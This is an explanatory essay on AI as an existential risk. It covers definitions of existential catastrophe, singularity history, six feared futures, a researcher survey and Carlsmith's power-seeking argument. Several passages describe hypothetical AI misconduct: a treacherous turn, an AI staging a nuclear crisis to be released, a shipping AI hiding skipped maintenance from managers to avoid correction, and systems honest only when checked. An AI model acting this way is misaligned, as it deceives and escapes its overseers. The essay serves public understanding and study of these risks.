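# Hostile AI, human extinction and civilisational reset: how seriously they are taken as existential risks

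## What makes a catastrophe an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002. Researchers now discuss nuclear war, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI) as possible existential risks, but they disagree about which could be that severe.

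AI stands out on that list because many people know the idea of machines ending humanity from films, but researchers also assess it as a risk. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives AI its own section beside nuclear war and biological agents, but adds that many research leaders consider extinction through AI highly unlikely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. They also drop the main premise of such films, the conscious machine that turns on its makers, because a system could do great harm without consciousness or ill will.

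### Bostrom's grid and Ord's "potential"

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly each person suffers), with probability as a third dimension. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. Among personal risks, having a car stolen is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Local risks include a recession in one country, which is endurable, and genocide, which is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because people can recover from it or find ways to cope. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

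Bostrom used "terminal" to cover more than death. For an individual, he counted permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, because both take away most of life's possibilities even though the victim survives. Humanity could also survive an event that is terminal in this sense.

Bostrom classed some terrible events as endurable risks, including a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He added that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical reading of his work, objects that this scheme demotes mass suffering to a lesser category and excludes genocide by definition, because genocide strikes one people and not the whole species. This is not a very strong objection to the label itself, which covers only irreversible damage to all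 of humanity and is not a ranking of horrors. The objection has more force once people use the label to decide where money and effort should go, as Bostrom (2013) proposes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. His rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The 2013 paper also tightened the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and irreversible loss of that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why the first clause specifies both "premature" and "Earth-originating intelligent life". She points out that humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, if only through the heat death of the universe,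 so extinction is a catastrophe only when it comes early. *Homo sapiens* could also vanish without any disaster if our descendants evolved into a different species.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). He does not intend "humanity" to exclude the value of animals, or of whoever might succeed us.

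"Potential" is the difficult word in both definitions, because it requires a judgement about what humanity ought to be able to become. Bostrom's 2013 answer relies on "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. By that standard, a peaceful world that levelled off for ever somewhat above today's technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even though many people would be glad to live there. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the research field, asks scholars to state their moral assumptions openly, and the importance of technological maturity is an assumption that needs stating. A less demanding test is whether humanity has permanently and drastically lost its potential for a good future. People can still disagree about what "good" means, but this test does not assume a particular level of technology.

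### The wider class of global catastrophes

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm that most of humanity may survive and recover from. There is no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a proposal by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage should qualify, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people.

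The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, or about 1–5% of everyone then alive. That range is well above the first threshold for a global catastrophe but below the second. The pandemic was certainly not an existential catastrophe, since the world population kept growing over the following century.

### Three endpoints

Human extinction is the simplest endpoint to define because it means that no living human remains. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this definition strictly. A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. If the survivors could not have children, extinction would occur only when the last of them died. Anyone who claims that something could cause extinction must therefore explain how it would reach people who live far apart, in very different circumstances, and who do not all depend on the same infrastructure.

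In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never regain an advanced civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a catastrophe that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for ever. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why the survivors would fail to rebuild. By Sienicki and Sienicki's criterion, societies recover if they regain the capacities that a viable human future requires, even if their institutions and machines differ from today's.

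Civilisation can survive permanent disempowerment. People may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost the ability to steer their future. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the catastrophe is the permanent loss of any realistic way to take back decisions handed to machines. Handing over decisions is not enough by itself, since people delegate all the time and take decisions back when they dislike the results.

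Ord's third category, in *The precipice* (2020), is an "unrecoverable dystopia", a civilisation locked into a terrible form with little or no value. The example he gave Fitch was a totalitarian regime that enslaves the world, which would still leave a few humans in control. This differs a little from a benevolent machine government that cannot be removed, which would leave no humans in control but need not make anyone miserable. Whether such a government belongs in the same class as extinction is a question of values, and Sienicki and Sienicki concede that their classification depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter.

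### Why permanence counts for more than the death toll

Suppose an engineered virus spreads through a world of eight billion people. In the mildest scenario, it kills four billion, far more than any catastrophe in recorded history, but the survivors restore their power grids, hospitals and universities over the next century or two. This is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If 99% die and the remaining 80 million never rebuild an advanced civilisation, the catastrophe is existential even though humans survive. It is also existential if everyone dies.

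The death toll doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential, even though it rises from version to version. In the middle case, 99% of people die, but the catastrophe would not be existential if the 80 million survivors rebuilt after a thousand years. An AI takeover that gave AI systems permanent control of the world would be existential even if it killed nobody.

Bostrom traces the reasoning to a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion. His comparison works only if the surviving 1% recover. If they never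 do, both wars destroy most of what might have followed and the difference between them is much smaller, which is why unrecoverable collapse is classed with extinction.

Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom explicitly assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, including lives that may never begin. Greaves notes that on some "person-affecting" views, which roughly judge an outcome by its effect on particular people, it is less clear how bad extinction would be beyond the harm to those who die in it. Readers who hold such a view can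 set aside the 10^16 figure and still classify extinction as an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition does not require such a catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

Nobody can observe that a catastrophe is permanent. Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover, aided by AI, that looks very likely to last for ever. A witness would naturally call it an existential catastrophe but could not be certain, because the regime might still fall. Similarly, if a civilisation collapses and has not recovered by a particular date, that does not prove it never will. Calling any event short of extinction an existential catastrophe is therefore partly a forecast.

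The *risk* of such a catastrophe depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, which some of those involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because, given what was known then, there was some chance of disaster. Ord told Fitch that societies usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, but they can't learn to manage existential risks this way because the first error would leave no chance to try again.

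### The AI terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical route to superintelligence in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which do the same in turn, so that capability grows faster with each round. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes technology change too fast for people to foresee or follow. None of the three is a catastrophe in itself, and people who look forward to the singularity use the same terms.

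Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. In an extreme example Bostrom gave in 2002, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Misalignment can also be too slight to threaten anyone's survival, as when a chatbot flatters its users although its makers wanted it to be candid.

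Loss of control means, in broad terms, that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more strictly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. The report adds that misalignment makes loss of control more likely, and that experts disagree about how likely and how severe such scenarios are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Competitive pressure and trust in the systems' decisions drive the passive kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only the active kind, and only cases that no human intended.

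Other writers use "loss of control" much more loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and found no consensus. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the loss need not be irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition, which includes an AI system that merely deviates from the rules its operators set. Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees: "deviation", which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction. Their scheme does not cover all the existential endpoints, because they left out human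 disempowerment as too uncertain.

A report of "loss of control" may thus concern anything from an incident that engineers contained to human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even loss of control in the stricter sense, where people can never regain it, will not always lead to extinction.

### What "how likely is doom?" leaves out

People in the field often quote their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people define "doom" differently, though it generally includes extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating the probability. An estimate is meaningful only if it specifies the outcome, the date by which it would happen and the conditions assumed.

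Sienicki and Sienicki supply the bookkeeping. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints once an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation has happened. Then:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

The last term is there for gradual disempowerment, which needs no disaster to set it off.

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe before 2100, and a 90% chance that humanity would then avoid all three endpoints. The chance of reaching an endpoint through such a catastrophe is therefore 1%. She adds 4% for gradual disempowerment, for a total of 5%, and puts extinction alone at 0.2%. She also believes that an existential outcome can happen only if someone builds a superintelligence by 2100.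 She gives that a 25% chance, so her estimate if someone does build it is 20%. Asked for her p(doom), she could answer 0.2%, 5% or 20% without changing her mind. Moving the date from 2100 to 2200 could raise the first two figures but not lower them, because every outcome would have another century in which to occur.

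## Which disasters does popular writing set against the hopeful singularity?

Popular writers on the singularity mostly fear six things: a revolt of the machines, an indifferent superintelligence that destroys people, permanent rule by machines or their few owners, mass murder or war using AI, the slow displacement of people by machines, and a collapse that sends civilisation back to an earlier stage. Only some of these would be existential catastrophes. The fears and the hopes come from the same line of thought, and several of the people who developed it held both.

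### How the hope and the fear grew together

The fear that machines will displace humankind is much older than the word "singularity". Samuel Butler published the essay "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, identifies displacement as the most prominent theme of that literature, though some of the early writers hoped for an alliance between people and machines instead. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

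I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War, saw hope in the same idea. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. "Ultraintelligent" was his word for superintelligent, and he introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that because the machine would design its own successors, it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage often drop that proviso.

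Barrat thinks Good had the Cold War in mind and had already seen computers help win one war. In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote a short biographical note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out there. In it he said he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. The note is playful and gives only that one reason. Good did not retract his prediction of an intelligence explosion, but he had changed his mind about who would be in control afterwards.

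The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the world after it could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction "one possibility" and perhaps not the scariest. He suggested considering how people treat animals. He also thought that minds about as capable as ours might survive only as components in larger machines, and that some of these minds might be so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital today.

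Yet the same essay also describes a very hopeful future in which people become their own successors, live for as long as the universe allows and treat those who stay unaltered kindly. Even this future made Vinge uneasy, because a mind that never grew would repeat itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might lose all fellow feeling for the person it had once been. He concluded that the best case looked, from one angle, a lot like the worst. He also did not think that laws could prevent the singularity. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, a law forbids machines made in the form of a human mind, but Vinge argued that a society with such a law would only ensure that someone else built them first.

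The inventor Ray Kurzweil became the best-known optimist. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of work on AI and existential safety, contrasts him with Vinge. Kurzweil expected 20,000 years' worth of technological progress in the 21st century and dated the singularity to 2045. He set out the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The astronomer Martin Rees put both men at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden calls this scepticism reasonable because nobody at the time had a formal theory or observations to support such large claims.

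Kurzweil also indirectly prompted the most famous pessimistic essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and took home part of Kurzweil's next book, which foresaw near-immortality for people who merged with machines. Joy recalls reading a bleak passage in it about dependence on machines, then discovering that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

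Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as much as about robots, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. His most lurid example was "gray goo", tiny replicators that outcompete all natural life and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and that even Kurzweil, an optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", with no date attached.

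This pairing of hopes with fears is common in fiction too. In a 2019 study of about 300 works, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found four hopes for intelligent machines, each with a matching fear. People hope for immortality but fear losing their humanity, and hope for a life of ease but fear becoming obsolete. They want machines to gratify their desires but worry that people will then have no use for each other. They also want machines to give them power over enemies but worry that the machines will rise up. In each pair, the outcome depends largely on whether people keep control, which was also the concern of Good's proviso.

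Vinge's window for the singularity has four years left. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "the takeoff has started". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, replies that nobody has shown the self-sustaining improvement that Good and Vinge described. He accepts that existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software and improve algorithms used to train them, but says people still set the objectives. He compares the problem with the attempt to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have produced many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that partial successes add up to the whole. It is weaker as a forecast because software engineers, unlike the chemists, start with a complete working system that they can copy, alter and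 test.

### The six futures

These six are broad families. In the late 2010s, Turchin and Denkenberger identified several dozen scenarios in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, and sorted them by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause the disaster. "Narrow" AI does one kind of task, "young" AI is slightly above human level, and "mature" AI has taken over the planet. The responsible party may be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company that puts profit before safety, the AI itself, or many parties in an arms race. The AI's power indicates how long people have to prepare, and the responsible party indicates where to aim the precautions. One column of their table covers disasters that happen because nobody built the AI that could have prevented them, which is Good's original worry. They counted only extinction and the end of civilisation,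 so their classification leaves out a comfortable but permanent loss of control.

**Machine revolt** is the plot of *The Terminator* (1984). *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test that gives an AI model the dilemmas of fictional robots, describes the film's villain, Skynet, as a defence network assigned to analyse threats. Skynet determines that its creators are the greatest threat to global stability and prepares a nuclear strike on their cities. Researchers discuss a less dramatic version, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates with its makers until it no longer needs to. Turchin and Denkenberger stress that a young AI would have little time, because its owners might switch it off or a rival system might overtake it. It could, for example, stage a nuclear crisis so that its operators would release it to help them.

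They also question whether there would be only one such machine. They guess that about a hundred teams are trying to build general AI and that all would succeed within two years of each other. If they are right, the typical gap between one success and the next would be about seven days. That may be too short for the first system to gain a decisive lead, so several could take off at once and end up at war with each other.

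**An indifferent superintelligence** could cause disaster without being hostile to anyone. Bostrom's best-known story, as Burden retells it, works like his 2002 example of the mathematical problem, except that the task is to maximise paperclip production and the machine turns the Earth into a factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not help, because the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and may turn the planet into a counting machine to check. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a less dramatic version from the 1960s by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which people ask an advisory machine to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a baldness treatment, which between them activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination.

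The Kaczynski passage that alarmed Joy describes **rule by machines or by their owners**. In the first scenario, machines don't seize power. People let them make more and more decisions because the machines make them better. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to run without the machines, and switching them off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It may exterminate everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or keep them as contented as domestic animals. Vinge had hoped that technology which amplified human intelligence would be safer than AI, until a reader of his draft pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Turchin and Denkenberger think that surveillance with narrow AI could be enough for a world dictatorship, though they expect such a society to be fragile.

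In **misuse and war**, people intend the harm. Joy's example is Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. Joy remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. He argues that nuclear weapons required rare materials and large programmes, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge. Knowledge alone may not be enough, since someone still has to make the pathogen and spread it. War could also begin without anyone wanting it. Computer mistakes have been a main cause of nuclear near misses, and Turchin and Denkenberger credit quick human intervention, such as that of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, with preventing war. They fear that a planning system could recommend a pre-emptive strike or a doomsday weapon as the way to "win".

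**Slow displacement** is the least dramatic of these disasters. In *Robot*, which Joy quotes at length, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas, northern mammals had replaced almost all of South America's marsupials. Robot industries would likewise compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could not afford to live. Moravec noted that governments could tax the robots and keep people in style, perhaps for a long while. The film *WALL-E* (2008) shows this comfortable version, and *Gnirut* (2018), an essay on handing human decisions to machines, asks whether people will end up like the film's humans, "fat and lazy, although potentially happy". When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, he was told that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant to reassure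 him, but getting used to gradual change is also how people could let this future arrive without resistance.

**Collapse and reset** is the plot of E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and depend on one vast machine for everything. When it breaks down, they die, and only a few exiles on the surface survive. The modern version begins with the failure of computers that control power, transport and food production. Turchin and Denkenberger judge that malicious software would not cause extinction if it hit only one kind of target, but that an attack on nearly all computerised systems could be a global catastrophe.

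| Feared future | Endpoint | Existential? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine revolt | War with machines; extinction or permanent disempowerment if people lose | Only if people lose for good | Malice in the films; in the treacherous turn, an AI somewhat above human level |
| Indifferent superintelligence | Extinction | Yes | Superintelligence |
| Rule by machines or their owners | Permanent disempowerment, or a lasting dystopia | Yes, if nobody can ever undo it | Neither; a ruthless elite adds human malice |
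| Misuse and AI-triggered war | Mass death; at worst extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Only at worst | Human malice for misuse; neither for accidental war |
| Slow displacement | Permanent disempowerment, perhaps followed by extinction | Yes, if irreversible | Neither |
| Collapse and reset | Loss of industrial society | Only if rebuilding never succeeds | Neither |

Of the six disasters, only the indifferent superintelligence is existential in every version, and only it strictly requires a superintelligence. Klainerman's doubts about runaway self-improvement therefore apply mainly to that disaster. Someone who shares those doubts can still worry about the other five, but has to explain why the damage would be permanent.

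### Which scenario did researchers think likeliest?

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety and governance and some of them independent, and 75 replied. They published a summary in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. An answer of 10% is therefore a scenario's share of the total risk from AI, which these estimates don't measure.

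The survey described five scenarios:

- "Superintelligence", in which a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence, and that later fail catastrophically. This comes from "What failure looks like" (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.
- AI systems that pursue goals which are easy to measure instead of the things people care about, so that people permanently lose some influence over the future. This is the other half of Christiano's essay.
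- A war between humans that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.
- Deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

There was no clear favourite. The median estimates for the five all lay between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" came out higher, at 20%. Some respondents described what they had in mind under "other", and most of those scenarios had never appeared in public. The three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over the future received a median of 50% between them. (This is more than the sum of their separate medians, which is quite possible, because medians do not add up as averages do.)

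Respondents disagreed a great deal, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty). Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the findings cautiously and said they would do many things differently in another survey.

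The respondents had chosen to work on these risks, so their answers don't show what AI researchers in general believed. The answers are also six years old and predate ChatGPT by more than two years. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Clarke and colleagues note that these respondents did not necessarily find the scenario less plausible, as they may have come to expect another disaster to happen first. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. One was the slow loss of influence, now called gradual disempowerment, which has its own term in Sienicki and Sienicki's equation.

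### What fiction gets wrong, and what it gets right

The clearest mistake in popular writing is the idea that machines will hate us. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the academic debate, reports that nearly all serious accounts of the singularity reject the robot uprising because it assumes that human traits would simply appear in a machine. The danger these accounts describe comes from machines being indifferent to humans.

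In the hotel bar in 1998, the philosopher John Searle objected to Kurzweil that robots could not be conscious. If he was right, there is little point in hoping to live on as a machine, because the machine would feel nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger include among their risks a world where everybody has moved into a computer and life looks full and happy, but nobody is conscious to enjoy it. They consider this unlikely. The six fears don't depend on whether machines can be conscious.

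Robot armies get more attention than they deserve. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss "slaughterbots", the small killer drones in a video that spread widely in 2017, and conclude that such drones are more likely to make the world less stable than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves. Some of their other worries are less dramatic, such as a computer virus that reads a person's email and writes convincing messages in the style of that person's friends. At the time they had to argue that software would be able to do this, but any good chatbot can now write such messages.

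Films and novels also need survivors, and this distorts their portrayal of the risk more than the robots do. In *The Terminator*, the most famous machine apocalypse in cinema, the human resistance is defeating Skynet. Because humanity recovers, the disaster does not meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. The passengers in *WALL-E* take back their ship and return to Earth, and Forster leaves people alive on the surface. People who know these risks mainly from the screen have therefore seen mostly disasters that humanity recovers from.

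Fiction is better at showing how people get into trouble. Skynet can destroy cities because a government trusted it to run its weapons. Lem's machine carries out a dangerous human instruction, and Forster's characters have forgotten how to live without the machine that feeds them. People could make all of these mistakes with a machine that was neither hostile nor very intelligent.

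## Why might an AI that hates no one threaten everyone?

An AI that hates no one could threaten everyone if it pursued a goal its makers had not intended and was capable enough to stop them from correcting it. This loss-of-control argument has four steps. First, developers build capable systems that plan and act towards goals. Second, some of those goals differ from the intended ones. Third, the systems act to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both make nearly any goal easier to reach. Fourth, people fail to correct the systems in time.

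*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits this argument into six premises, assigns a probability to each and estimates about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Some writers think even that is far too low, while others think the argument is wrong about how technology spreads and how people control it.

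### How a wrong goal leads to a struggle for control

A shipping company might train an AI system to raise quarterly profit and let it run accounts, sign contracts and write software. The system might then find that skipping maintenance raises profit. Managers who noticed could change its instructions, but this remedy would be less reliable if the system could predict their response. It would earn less profit once they changed its goal, so hiding the skipped maintenance would serve its current goal better than revealing it. Extra money, computing power and copies of itself on other machines would also serve that goal.

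Carlsmith traces wrong goals to problems with "proxies" and with "search". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as using profit to judge how well a company is run. A system that optimises hard for the proxy can fail to achieve the real aim, a problem that *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls specification gaming. The problem with search comes from how modern systems are made. Developers adjust a system until it performs well on some measure of behaviour, rather than writing its objectives line by line, and systems with quite different objectives could all perform well on the same measure. For example, a system that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to be honest only when someone checks will pass the same tests.

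A power-seeking AI system, unlike an ordinary industrial accident, would work against the people cleaning up the damage. Carlsmith contrasts it with a nuclear meltdown, which does terrible damage but does not actively oppose the cleanup.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such behaviour depends on the system's objective and constraints, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power. The shipping system would gain little by avoiding correction if its task ended at midnight and nothing afterwards counted towards its goal.

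Carlsmith uses suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose, to counter the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish. A program built to play suicide chess will get better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, but it will not start trying to win or to relieve poverty.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. They need not be superintelligent, because they could be mediocre at everything else. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people.

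Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
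| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that did not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his total now exceeded 10%, but he did not change the six original figures.

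The total is very sensitive to its inputs. A reader who gives each of the six premises 90% gets 0.9^6, or 53%, while one who gives each 50% gets less than 2%. To reach a total of 90%, the six figures have to average about 98%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

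The 5% also allows for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If someone can, his figures imply a risk of about 8%, or about 10% if there are also strong incentives to build them. Someone who has become sure of these first two premises since 2021 should therefore roughly double the original estimate, even if they have learned nothing new about whether the systems would be dangerous.

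Critics suspect that splitting the argument into steps lowers the final estimate. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each added step reduces the total. They may also fail to imagine properly how the world would look if the earlier steps had come true. Carlsmith, who knew of both problems, reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he conceded that by then he was used to his first answer. He added that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. A commenter in the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought that was an awful lot of confidence.

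However, Carlsmith had more general doubts about the story. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he generally expects such visions of the future to be wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with people who already worried about it.

### Will anyone build such systems?

Carlsmith's first premise looks stronger than it did in 2021. The evaluation organisation METR times tasks by how long a skilled person would need, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that point with its tasks. Most of these are software tasks with a clear test of success, so they give better evidence about planning and technical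 skill than about persuasion or political strategy.

The philosopher David Thorstad has given some of the most careful reasons to doubt that such progress will keep accelerating. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human researcher would still have to wait for a chip factory to be built.

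People who expect an explosion reply that AI could ease these shortages too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports the idea that AI might speed up the design and production of better chips. Copying AI researchers would also be much cheaper than training human ones, so their number might grow fast enough to make up for harder problems, though whether it would is an empirical question.

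The evidence on that question is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings under human supervision. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results. AI is clearly speeding up parts of the work, but neither source shows that each generation will improve the next by a growing amount.

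Carlsmith's argument can survive Thorstad's objection because it does not require an explosion, only that APS systems arrive by 2070, even if progress is slow. Thorstad's case mainly changes how much time people would have to notice and fix problems, which matters for the fifth premise.

The second premise fails if companies don't need systems that plan. Carlsmith gave it a 20% chance of being false, mostly because a collection of specialised tools might do the work without any single system that understands the whole. That looked more plausible in 2021. AI companies now build and sell agents that carry out long tasks, so they evidently see a strong incentive for planning, if not yet for every property of an APS system.

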